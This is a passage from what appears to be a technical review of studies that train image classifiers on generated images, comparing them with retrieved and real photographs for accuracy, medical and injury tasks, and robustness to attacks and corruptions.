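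The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in images, because steering by entropy makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate. Even if every image were steered, generation would take about a quarter of the time on ImageNet-100 and a tenth on ImageNet. Compared with earlier published work, the method needed 3.4 times fewer images on ImageNet-100 and, according to the paper's summary, 8 times fewer on ImageNet.

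Accuracy fell when the added images were too difficult. In a separate test, they trained on 130,000 ordinary images and then added the 130,000 most uncertain generated images from pools of different sizes. As the pool grew and the selection became stricter, accuracy rose and then fell, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers. Accuracy did the same as they steered more strongly by entropy. Their theory, which covers a simple linear classifier, also predicts a peak.

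The difficulty of the images also changed during training. Images that the classifier got wrong when they were added had often been easier for it earlier, so a set chosen in advance would have missed some of them.

#### Accuracy under natural shift

| Training images | ImageNet (clean) | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 82.6% | 70.9% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
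| 64 million generated in advance (earlier work) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million from Deliberate Practice | 55.1% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

Compared with training on the 64 million images, Deliberate Practice added 1.1 points on clean images and 3.3 to 4.7 points on the shifted sets. This suggests some added robustness, although the two studies may have differed in other ways, such as their training recipes. On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice also gained about 9 to 17 points on three shifted sets, but the earlier classifier led by six points on ImageNet-V2. That classifier scored only one point lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while one trained on photographs scored twelve points lower, so the two studies may have used different versions of the test set.

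### Augmenting only the photographs learned late

Researchers can also target generated images by choosing which photographs to edit. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a classifier for a few epochs and use its outputs to divide each class into two groups. They then edit only the photographs in the group with the higher average loss, where the object is often small, partly hidden or hard to pick out from clutter.

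The argument starts from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that often produces more accurate classifiers than standard training. In a simplified model, SAM learns strong and weak visual features at more even speeds than standard training does. Adding examples of the weak features should have a similar effect. But copying the photographs also repeats their noise, meaning their accidental details, and k copies pull the classifier k times as strongly towards memorizing it. A good edit avoids this by keeping the weak feature and changing the noise.

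The proofs only compare edited photographs with copies of the same photographs, so the claim that editing the remaining photographs is harmful rests on the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested both alternatives on ImageNet, training for 16 epochs.

| Images added | Photographs augmented | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.23% | 73.24% |
| Copies of photographs learned late | 65% | 68.86% | 74.04% |
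| Edits of all photographs | 100% | 68.95% | 73.72% |
| Edits of photographs learned late | 65% | 69.28% | 74.77% |

Targeted editing beat editing every photograph by 0.33 and 1.05 points and used about a third fewer generated images. But copying the difficult photographs, which needs no generator, achieved about four fifths of the total gain for the ResNet-18 and half for the ResNet-50. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the classifier these photographs more often.

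On CIFAR-10, augmenting only a targeted subset of about 30% of the photographs gave an error of 3.81%, compared with 4.20% when every photograph was augmented. Both runs also applied TrivialAugment to the added images. When the number of extra versions of each selected photograph increased from one to four, the error rose from 4.79% to 4.98% with copies but fell from 4.57% to 4.42% with generated edits.

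In flower classification, adding DiffuseMix pictures for every photograph raised the error from 8.55% to 8.92%, while adding them only for targeted photographs lowered it to 8.08%. The often-quoted gain of up to 2.8 points is relative to training without augmentation and comes from TinyImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues augmented about 60% of the photographs. On the CIFAR datasets, they augmented 30% to 40%.

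### UtilGen: learning which images are useful

*UtilGen* (2025) replaces fixed rules about difficulty with a small network that learns a weight for each training image. The weights are chosen so that a classifier trained with them has a low loss on validation images. The method then uses the weights to fine-tune the generator on pairs of high-weight and low-weight images, and to adjust the prompt and starting noise to produce more useful images.

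Across eight datasets, the paper reports average clean accuracy 3.87% higher than the best earlier method for generating images. This difference does not measure the gain from adding generated images to photographs.

The scoring network's only input is the classifier's loss on each picture, so it cannot distinguish a difficult picture with the right label from a mislabeled one when their losses are equal. When adjusting prompts, *UtilGen* also rewards similarity to real images of the class, as measured by CLIP, which should prevent some of these errors.

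### Which settings carry over to other datasets

Two studies found that newer versions of Stable Diffusion did not make better training images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained classifiers on 130,000 generated ImageNet-100 images and reached 59.24% with version 1.5, 55.92% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with the larger XL model. They suspect that the newer models produce less varied pictures. Li and colleagues found little difference between versions on general objects, but on birds with five photographs per class, Diff-Aug reached 60.36% with version 1.5 and only 44.65% with version 3.5, worse than using no generated images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every version with the procedure used for 1.5, so the newer ones might do better with a different procedure.

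Moderately reducing image quality to speed up generation also seems safe. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, cutting the denoising steps from 25 to 10 changed accuracy by less than half a point and made generation about 2.5 times as fast. Wang and colleagues found similar results in adversarial training, though cutting to five steps did serious harm there.

The best edit strength, by contrast, varied greatly.

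| Training photographs | Generator | Best or chosen strength |
|---|---|---|
| General objects, small training sets | Not fine-tuned | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, full training set | Not fine-tuned | About 0.5 |
| Birds and aircraft, 1 to 10 per class | Not fine-tuned | 0.1 |
| Birds and aircraft, 1 to 10 per class | Fine-tuned | Usually 0.9 |
| Blood cells and skin lesions | Fine-tuned or not | 0.3 for most methods |

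The CIFAR-10 figure comes from Nguyen and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues. A strong edit helps if the generator can redraw the class accurately, but otherwise it mostly adds label errors. On ImageNet-100, raising the edit strength from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Real Guidance's accuracy from 66.30% to 77.12%.

The best number of images also varies. On Caltech-101, accuracy was still rising at 20 generated images per photograph, while on TinyImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that error was lowest with three per selected photograph and higher with four. These settings need tuning on validation photographs that the generator has not seen. If the goal is robustness, the validation set should also include images altered in the relevant ways, since almost all the settings above were chosen for clean accuracy.

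## Comparisons with real images, in general and specialised fields

Most of the experiments so far compared adding generated images with adding no images, or with adding altered copies of the training photographs. A third option is to add more real photographs, including the ones the generator was trained on. Photographs of everyday objects are often easy to find on the web, but photographs of injuries or rare diseases may not exist in any public collection.

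### The retrieval control

When training on Stable Diffusion images improves a classifier, the gain can come from the extra data the generator was trained on or from generation itself. Researchers use a retrieval control to separate the two. They search the generator's training data for photographs of the required classes, take as many as there are generated images, and train the same classifier on each set.

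There is a theoretical reason to expect the photographs to do better. A generator turns its training data D into images G, so by the data processing inequality

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D),

where W is the visual world and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated images cannot reveal more about the world than D did. But the inequality compares G with all of D, while a classifier trains on a small selection, and a generator could in principle pack more useful information into 100,000 images than a search would find. Stable Diffusion also relies on a text encoder with training data of its own.

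Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) ran this control in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training data, LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images.

1. To retrieve photographs, they searched for captions that contain the class name. For abstract classes, such as a "lined" texture, they instead looked for images and captions with CLIP embeddings close to a description of the class.
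2. To generate images, they had a language model write varied captions for each class and gave these to Stable Diffusion.
3. They scored every image in both sets with CLIP and kept the top 30% of each class.
4. They removed retrieved photographs that closely matched a test image.
5. They fine-tuned a CLIP image network on each set and tested it on real photographs.

They measured both zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy on clean images. For zero-shot accuracy, they used the fine-tuned network directly, without any of the benchmark's training photographs. For linear-probe accuracy, they froze the network and trained a new final layer on those photographs, which tests how useful the network's features are.

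| Dataset | Effect of generated images | Effect of retrieved photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | Linear probe 64.9% → 68.7% with 139,000 images | Linear probe 64.9% → 82.7% with 139,000 images |
| DTD (textures) | Zero-shot 56.3% → 59.6% with 110,000 images, falling with more | At least as good at equal numbers |
| ImageNet | Zero-shot accuracy fell | Zero-shot accuracy rose |
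| Oxford Flowers | Zero-shot accuracy fell | Zero-shot accuracy rose |
| Stanford Cars | Zero-shot accuracy fell | Accuracy did not fall |

Retrieved photographs matched or beat the same number of generated images on all five datasets. On aircraft, where generated images helped most, photographs gave more than four times the gain.

A generator can keep producing images after the search has run out of photographs, so using more generated images might compensate for each one being less useful. On aircraft, it took 500,000 generated images to match the linear-probe accuracy of 15,000 retrieved photographs, about 72%. At the speed Geng and colleagues report, and with 70% of the output discarded, producing those 500,000 images takes nearly 1,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor. On ImageNet, flowers and cars, adding more generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy further and barely changed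 linear-probe accuracy.

The two aircraft classifiers had equal linear-probe accuracy, but the one trained on photographs reached 39.5% zero-shot accuracy, compared with 28.9% for the one trained on generated images. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated images look enough like aircraft to improve the network's general features, but contain errors in the details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew a different arrangement.

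#### Checks on the result

Retrieval might have an unfair advantage if it had found the benchmarks' own photographs, so Geng and colleagues also removed close matches to the benchmarks' training images. These matches made up 5.6% of the retrieved photographs for ImageNet and less for the other datasets, and removing them hardly changed the results. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3 also did worse than retrieved photographs, as did images generated from prompts written in two other ways.

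The classifier's CLIP network was pretrained on LAION-2B, so its pretraining data probably already included most of the retrieved photographs. Training on these photographs still helped, so much of the benefit came from focusing training on the relevant classes rather than from new information. Earlier studies that compared targeted generated images with untargeted web photographs had credited this benefit to the generator.

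Geng and colleagues tested whether generated images supply something that the photographs lack by combining generated images of aircraft with all 139,000 retrieved photographs. Accuracy was well below that from training on the photographs alone.

The CLIP filter did not keep poor images out of the generated set. On average, CLIP scored the generated images at least as highly as the retrieved ones. Three generated pictures labelled "flute" looked nothing like flutes, yet they scored between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 that was enough to put a retrieved flute photograph in the top 30%.

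Retrieval can also fail. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) describes a search of a smaller LAION subset, 12 million images chosen for their visual appeal. The search kept up to 1,000 of the best CLIP matches for each class, but the images often did not show the class, with beetles as one example. Editing a few known photographs produced relevant images more consistently. The strength of a retrieval control therefore depends on both the image collection and the search method.

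### Adding generator artifacts by degrees

Generated images differ from photographs in fine texture, such as blurred edges and smeared eyes, and in what they show. To find out which difference matters more, Geng and colleagues edited the retrieved photographs with SDEdit at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Weak edits add some of the generator's texture but keep the content, while strong edits change both.

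Even the weakest edit lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet did not drop significantly until the strength reached 0.5. The difference makes sense, because two aircraft models may differ only in a few small parts, whereas a tabby cat with smeared fur is still obviously a cat. Some of the loss at low strengths may also come from Stable Diffusion's compression, which every edited image goes through no matter how little noise is added.

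Aircraft photographs edited at a strength of 0.5 had strong artifacts but still showed the correct engines and wheels, and they trained better classifiers than fully generated images. Artifacts therefore explain only part of the shortfall, and wrong content explains much of the rest. At strengths of 0.6 and above, the edits also damaged the engines and wheels, yet the edited photographs still did better than fully generated images. Geng and colleagues think this is because the edited photographs kept the aircraft's position in the frame and its surroundings from the real ones.

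These results help explain why, when Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the generator, birds and aircraft needed much weaker edits than general objects.

### Training from scratch on part of ImageNet

A classifier trained from scratch has not seen the web photographs before, so retrieving them could help it more. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieved LAION images worked better than Stable Diffusion images for such classifiers when real data was scarce. In that work, the two were about equal on the full ImageNet.

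The most detailed of these earlier comparisons started with a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs, and doubled the training set in different ways. The figures are the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Images added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, varied prompts | 60.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the photographs | 61.2% |
| Photographs retrieved from LAION | 62.6% |
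| Further ImageNet photographs | 70.2% |

Photographs retrieved from LAION beat the best generated images by 1.4 points, but additional ImageNet photographs beat the retrieved ones by 7.6 points. Sharing a source with the test set and having reliable labels evidently helped more than being real. LAION pictures differ in style from ImageNet's older photographs, and a search for "papillon", a breed of dog, can return pictures of something else.

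Roughly four to five times as many generated images were needed to match the accuracy achieved with retrieved photographs. On the full ImageNet, the advantage of retrieval almost disappeared: accuracy was 79.0% with retrieved photographs, 78.8% with the best generated images and 76.1% with the original training set alone. Retrieval also needed much less computation. It took about 28 hours on an ordinary computer, mostly for downloading, while generating the images for the smaller experiment took 867 GPU-hours.

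### How many generated images equal one photograph

The number of generated images that gives the same accuracy as one extra photograph is a kind of exchange rate. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* estimates it by holding back part of a dataset. With CIFAR-10, for example, the researchers start with 5,000 photographs, then add either some of the remaining photographs or generated images, and compare the resulting accuracies. They fit a curve to many such runs and obtain a formula of the form

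s/b ≈ c₁^(b/k) × (c₂^(r/b) − 1).

Here b is the number of photographs at the start, r is the number of real photographs added, and s is the number of generated images that would have the same effect. The constants c₁ and c₂ come from the fit, and k is a fixed unit for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 with a generator trained only on the starting photographs, c₁ = 0.88, c₂ = 2.53 and k = 5,000. Doubling a set of 5,000 photographs (r/b = 1) is then worth

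s/b ≈ 0.88 × (2.53 − 1) ≈ 1.35,

or about 6,700 generated images in place of 5,000 photographs. Adding 10,000 photographs (r/b = 2) is worth 0.88 × (2.53² − 1) ≈ 4.75, or nearly 24,000 generated images. The rate therefore rises from 1.35 to about 2.4 generated images per photograph, because each further generated image adds less.

The next table applies the formulas to doubling the starting set. Each figure is the number of generated images that replace one photograph.

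| Starting photographs | Generator trained only on those photographs | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 | 0.8 | 25 |
| ImageNet-100, 26,000 | 33 | 1.6 |

The exchange rate between generated and real images depends on the dataset and the generator. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained on the dataset produced images closer to the real ones than Stable Diffusion did (an FID of 8.3 against 27.2), and fewer of them were needed. On ImageNet-100, Stable Diffusion did better on both counts. Its photographs are larger and more varied than those in CIFAR-10, and the generator trained only on them produced many distorted pictures. Variety within each class measured 2.09 for real images and 1.17 for generated ones, so extra generated images soon repeated what the classifier had already learned. A vision transformer gave similar exchange rates on ImageNet-100,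 about 35 and 2.5.

The large difference between the two generators on ImageNet-100 is more trustworthy than any single value. The paper concludes that generated images are always worth less than the same number of photographs, but its formula gives a rate of 0.8 for CIFAR-10 with 25,000 photographs, which would make a generated image worth more than a real one. On blood-cell images, the rate similarly falls from 2.1 with 1,200 photographs to below 0.6 with 6,000. The formula has no theoretical basis, and a curve fitted to a limited number of runs can be wrong by this much.

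#### A large detectable difference that did little harm

In the same paper, a ResNet-110 trained to tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones was right more than 98% of the time. If the test used equal numbers of both kinds, the total variation distance d_TV between real and generated images is at least 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. This is surprisingly far above Kua and Song's estimates for their better CIFAR-10 generators, which were between 0.03 and 0.10.

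The two comparisons used different generators and different methods. Kua and Song looked for differences that change an object classifier's error rate, while the ResNet-110 could use any difference, including faint texture unrelated to the class. The features that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier uses overlapped heavily between real and generated images. This overlap is further evidence that bounds based on d_TV are too pessimistic.

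### Do the comparisons cover robustness?

The retrieval and exchange-rate figures above all measure clean accuracy. Geng and colleagues leave robustness to future work, and *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* reports only accuracy on ordinary test images.

Gowal and colleagues ran adversarial training experiments, and Yuan and colleagues ran a retrieval test that covered natural distribution shift. Both provide partial evidence, and neither suggests that generated images have a special advantage for robustness when suitable photographs are available.

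The case for generating images is stronger when few real photos exist. A search for a cow in a swimming pool may find nothing, but a generator can combine the two. Geng and colleagues recommend generating combinations that are rare or missing in the generator's training data, though they did not test this.

### Five injury classification tasks

In specialised fields, there may be no real images to retrieve. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, studied one such case, a robot system that looks for injured people after a disaster. Their dataset had 362 images of 211 subjects, all of them actors or medical manikins with simulated wounds. Four hours of staging and photography usually gave only 8 to 16 usable images. Every generator they ran themselves produced at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 GPU-hours.

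The five tasks were to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. For arms and legs, the classifier also had to tell wounds from amputations. The researchers put about 70% of the subjects in the training set and the rest in the validation set, so no person appeared in both.

They measured macro-recall, the share of images in each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over the classes. If 90 people have no head injury and 10 do, a classifier that always answers "no injury" is 90% accurate, but its macro-recall is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. Without augmentation, the classifiers always chose the most common class.

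Each method then enlarged every class to 2,000 training images. The methods fall into three groups.

- StyleGAN2, Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth learned from the training photographs and generated new pictures. DreamBooth fine-tunes a diffusion model to link a new word to a few example pictures.
- Img2Img, Img2Img with DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter made variations of individual photographs. Img2Img works like SDEdit, while IP-Adapter uses a photograph's features in place of a text prompt.
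- OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 worked from text prompts alone and never saw the dataset.

The control was AugMix, a form of traditional augmentation.

#### Changes in recall

The main experiment used a frozen general-purpose network, DINOv2, with a small classifier on top. No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, training every layer. The table gives the change in macro-recall compared with AugMix, in percentage points.

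| Added images | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
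| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

The results for the editing methods are better than the paper's conclusion suggests. All three beat AugMix on average, and Img2Img with DreamBooth beat it on four tasks and trailed it by less than a point on the fifth. Images generated from scratch did worse than AugMix on average with every generator.

However, the validation sets held only about 63 subjects, and some classes were rare, so even differences of several points may be due to chance. In a two-class task, if one class has ten validation images, classifying one more of them correctly raises macro-recall by five points. IP-Adapter's average lead also comes almost entirely from its results on head injuries.

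Results for images from gpt-image-1.5 depended heavily on the classifier. With the frozen network, they gave an unusually high recall of 82.5% for bleeding, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to exaggerated wounds that are easy to detect. With the ResNet-50, images from the same model were 15.2 points worse than AugMix. For torso injuries, their recall with the frozen network was 47.0%, lower than a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

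The amount of generated data did not explain the weak results. The researchers tried four mixing ratios with three of the generators and averaged macro-recall over the five tasks.

| Added images | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 62.1% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Img2Img | 59.6% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 58.2% |
| gpt-image-1.5 | 56.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

Each generator had a different best ratio, but recall fell for all three between α = 5 and α = 10.

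#### Generated injuries were easier to recognise

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the generated images were too simple to teach the classifier much. They chose about 50 good examples from each of five generators and used them to test classifiers that had been trained with AugMix on real images only. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones. Many generated images showed a clean, well-lit wound from a convenient angle, while real ones were often dark, dirty or partly hidden.

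The way they chose the pictures probably enlarged this difference, because a person who selects clear pictures with an obvious label will tend to select easy ones. The result does not hold for generated images in general. Bansal and Grover's ImageNet classifier did much worse on Stable Diffusion pictures than on photographs, partly because uncurated pictures include wrong or unusual ones. But the result does suggest a problem for researchers who check every image by hand, since removing the bad images may leave mostly images that the classifier can already handle.

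The hand-picked images did help somewhat when the researchers added them to the real photographs and applied AugMix to both. Img2Img examples improved performance on four of the five tasks but reduced it on leg injuries. DreamBooth and gpt-image-1.5 examples reduced performance on most tasks.

#### A larger set of weld images

To check whether the small dataset had caused the earlier result, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on images of robot welds, sorted into good and defective. They started with 500 photographs per class and again enlarged each class to 2,000 images. AugMix gave a macro-recall of 80.5%, and the five generators gave 75.4% to 77.8%.

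The paper takes this as a second failure for generated images, but the real-only figure in the same comparison, 77.5%, appears to come from 2,000 photographs per class. If so, Img2Img did as well with a quarter as many photographs. The comparison does show that a method using far fewer resources did better, but it cannot show how much the generated images contributed, because it has no unaugmented run with 500 photographs per class.

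### Medical studies with better results

Other medical studies have found clearer benefits. Zhang and colleagues cite Sagers and colleagues, who found that diffusion images improved skin disease classification and made it more robust across demographic groups, and Akrout and colleagues, who found gains in classifying skin lesions.

In medical imaging, generated images can be better training data than retrieved ones. Zhou, Sahak and Ba (2023) adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a ResNet on its output. According to Geng and colleagues, this classifier did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. Web collections contain few good medical images, so retrieval is a much weaker control for medicine than for cats or aircraft.

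Fertility clinics grade embryos by their appearance before choosing one to implant. A newer study, *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), reports that adding generated images could improve a ResNet's grading even when the real dataset was already large. The researchers also replaced increasing shares of the real images with generated ones of the same grade, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy fell significantly for every classifier and every guidance setting once they had replaced more than 60% of the real images. The test measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness to images from another clinic.

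### What could explain the different results

No experiment changes one condition at a time between the successful and unsuccessful medical studies, so the explanations below are plausible rather than proven.

A generator can only draw what it has learned from its training data. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate types of blood cell, but the pictures looked nothing like the real images. Names such as "basophil" were little more useful as prompts than "class A" would have been. A generator trained from scratch on the blood-cell images produced convincing ones, and adding four of these per real image raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%. Outside data is therefore useful in medicine only if it includes the right kind of image or if fine-tuning can make up for the lack of such images.

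The number of examples fine-tuning needs depends on how much the images vary. Clinics usually take skin, blood-cell or X-ray images at a standard distance and in standard light. The injury photographs varied in viewpoint, lighting, background and pose, and the generators had only about 250 of them to learn from. Under these conditions, StyleGAN2 partly copied its training images, Stable Diffusion often drew scenes that did not fit the label, and DreamBooth produced pictures that were too much alike. Editing individual photographs avoided some of these problems because much of each picture was already correct. The edited images were also closer to the real ones in DINOv2's feature space, and across the methods, closer images went with larger gains.

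Rare classes can make generated images look more useful than they are. If a classifier ignores a rare disease, adding any reasonable pictures of it may help because they restore the balance between classes. Copying the existing photographs also restores that balance, so a study of rare classes needs a control with copies or traditional augmentation. Zhang and colleagues included both, which makes theirs a harder test than a comparison with the unbalanced dataset. However, a generator with suitable outside data might show a disease on a skin colour that is missing from the training photographs, which copies cannot do.

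The choice of test hospital may matter most for robustness. If the hospital that photographs most of the serious cases has a camera with a yellowish tint, a classifier can learn to use the tint as a shortcut for recognising serious cases. Generated images of serious and harmless cases in each hospital's style would weaken the shortcut, but a test at the hospital with the tinted camera would show little benefit, because the tint remains a useful clue there.

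However, the generator needs images from a second hospital to imitate it, as it had in Shidani and colleagues' experiment with brain scans. The injury study had no second source to imitate, because its training and test images came from the same collection and differed only in the people they showed. Its results are therefore evidence about learning from very few photographs, not about whether generated images would help the robots at a real disaster site.

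## Robustness tests of models trained only on generated images

Singh and colleagues compared four finished models trained on generated images, which they call synthetic clones, with nine models trained on real images. The comparison shows how a clone would behave if used as is, but the cause of that behavior is hard to identify because finished models differ in their training images, recipe, network design and clean accuracy all at once. A clone may do badly under attack because of its images or because it is a weaker classifier in general.

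### Where the clones came from

| Clone | Generated images | Training | Closest model trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | Supervised | ResNet-50, 1.2 million |
| ViT-B | 16 million | Supervised | ViT-B, 1.2 million |
| SynCLR | 600 million | Self-supervised | MoCo v3, 1.2 million |
| SynCLIP | 371 million | Matching images to captions | CLIP, 400 million |

The ResNet-50 clone comes from Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate as many images as ImageNet contains, prompting it with each class's name and dictionary definition. Lowering the guidance setting from the default of 7.5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 26.2% to 42.9%.

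Singh and colleagues compare this clone with a ResNet-50 that has a clean accuracy of 80.12%. Sariyildiz and colleagues list 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with a standard recipe and 80.1% for one trained with an improved recipe. The baseline was therefore probably trained with a better recipe as well as on real images.

The ViT-B clone and SynCLIP come from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). SynCLR learned to give similar features to images generated from the same caption.

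Singh and colleagues froze each self-supervised network, including SynCLR, and trained a final layer on ImageNet photographs, so SynCLR did not rely on generated images alone in these tests. When Sariyildiz and colleagues did the same with their ResNet-50 clone, its clean accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.4%. Some of SynCLR's advantage over the supervised clones may therefore come from real photographs.

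### Accuracy under attack and corruption

Singh and colleagues attacked every model with one-step FGSM and 20-step PGD, both with a perturbation limit of 1/255. They also tested the models on ten corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five from ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for scene depth.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corruptions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, real | 80.12% | 26.95% | 16.71% | 52.96% |
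| ResNet-50 clone | 42.89% | 2.12% | 1.27% | 14.37% |
| ViT-B, real | 76.78% | 27.39% | 20.45% | 53.55% |
| ViT-B clone | 50.96% | 8.84% | 5.06% | 25.37% |
| MoCo v3, real | 76.66% | 13.21% | 9.11% | 54.28% |
| SynCLR | 80.46% | 7.31% | 6.18% | 49.88% |
| CLIP, real | 68.27% | 8.75% | 6.31% | 45.6% |
| SynCLIP | 55.11% | 2.40% | 2.02% | 23.50% |

Every clone did worse than its counterpart under both attacks and on corrupted images. However, MAE, a self-supervised model trained on photographs, had the lowest FGSM score of all, 0.67%, so the training objective evidently matters a great deal too.

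MAE scored higher under PGD (1.34%) than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. This suggests that the attacks missed some harmful perturbations. Singh and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so all the models may be less robust than reported.

SynCLR's weakness on corrupted images came entirely from the ImageNet-C half of the test, where it averaged 40.4% against 50.4% for MoCo v3. On the 3D corruptions it was slightly ahead, at 59.4% against 58.1%. Singh and colleagues suggest that photographs already contain noise and blur, while generated images lack them. That may explain SynCLR's 14-point deficit on shot noise. It explains motion blur less well, since SynCLR was 11 points behind on the ImageNet-C version but matched MoCo v3 on one of the 3D versions.

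### Does the relative measure correct for weak classifiers?

Singh and colleagues divide attacked accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives 26.95/80.12 = 33.6% for the real ResNet-50 and 2.12/42.89 = 4.9% for the clone. This ratio does not reliably remove the effect of clean accuracy. Even when two classifiers are equally sensitive to an attack, the weaker one tends to lose a larger share of its correct answers because its correct predictions have smaller margins over the next class.

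A rough estimate assumes that each classifier's leads follow a bell curve with the same spread and that the attack lowers every lead by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the attack must lower the leads by 1.46 standard deviations to take the ResNet-50 trained on real images from 80.12% to 26.95%. The same drop would take a classifier from 42.89% to about 5.1%. Two equally sensitive classifiers would then keep 33.6% and 11.8% of their clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone could account for about three quarters of the observed difference.

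For the ViT-B pair, the same calculation predicts 9.5% accuracy under FGSM for the clone, close to the actual 8.84%. Judged by the ratio, this clone looks about half as robust as its counterpart (17.4% against 35.7%), but its lower clean accuracy might explain nearly all of the difference. These figures are only a guide, because the actual leads may not follow a bell curve.

Comparing models with similar clean accuracy avoids the problem. SynCLR and the ResNet-50 trained on real images both have about 80% clean accuracy, but under FGSM their accuracy falls to 7.31% and 26.95%, respectively. These two models differ in network design and training objective, so MoCo v3 is a better match for SynCLR. Both use a ViT-B network, learn by comparing images, and have a final layer trained on photographs. SynCLR was 3.8 points more accurate than MoCo v3 on clean images but 5.9 points less accurate under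 FGSM, so lower clean accuracy can't explain this gap in robustness.

I find the CLIP models the most convincing comparison. Fan and colleagues trained several versions with the same network and objective. The version trained on 64 million real images and the one trained on 371 million generated images both have 55% clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ratios imply that the version trained on real images has about 5% accuracy under FGSM and 24% on ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with about 2% and 17% for the version trained on generated images. Fan and colleagues used different batch sizes and learning rates for small and large training sets, but the comparison still suggests that the generated images account for part of the weakness.

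### Unfamiliar images, backgrounds and shape

The clones, especially SynCLR, did much better on some other tests. Each cell in the next table gives the score of the model trained on real images, then the clone's score.

| Pair | Out-of-distribution detection, AUROC (higher is better) | Background gap in points (lower is better) | Accuracy kept in unusual contexts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
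| ResNet-50 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 5.68 / 8.52 | 38.70% / 44.49% |
| ViT-B | 0.84 / 0.74 | 7.90 / 5.41 | 49.71% / 50.29% |
| MoCo v3 and SynCLR | 0.87 / 0.88 | 9.46 / 6.22 | 44.95% / 58.42% |
| CLIP and SynCLIP | 0.76 / 0.72 | 5.90 / 5.33 | 63.09% / 54.39% |

The background gap comes from the ImageNet-9 test. The last column is accuracy on images with two unusual attributes, such as location and weather, divided by accuracy on ordinary images. Both kinds of image come from FOCUS, a set of about 21,000 labelled images that includes scenes such as an aeroplane in a forest.

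SynCLR beat MoCo v3 on all three measures, but SynCLR was trained on 500 times as many images. DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on 142 million real images, was better than SynCLR at detecting unfamiliar images (0.91) and had a slightly smaller background gap (5.98), but kept less accuracy in unusual contexts (54.46%).

The background gap only compares accuracy on same-class backgrounds with accuracy on random ones, so a small gap can hide accuracy lost when objects are pasted onto new backgrounds of the same class. This change lowered the ResNet-50 clone's accuracy from 66.44% to 44.35%, while its counterpart's fell only from 95.43% to 87.04%.

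Most clones were well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images and reasonably well calibrated on ImageNet-R. All the models were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, and the clones were generally worse than the others.

The clones also tended to rely more on shape than on texture, and SynCLIP did so more than any other model. Singh and colleagues suspect that generated images have too little variety in texture. The clones' poor results on corrupted images add to the evidence from the earlier edge-map experiments that a preference for shape does not by itself make a classifier robust.

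### More images, other prompts and real data

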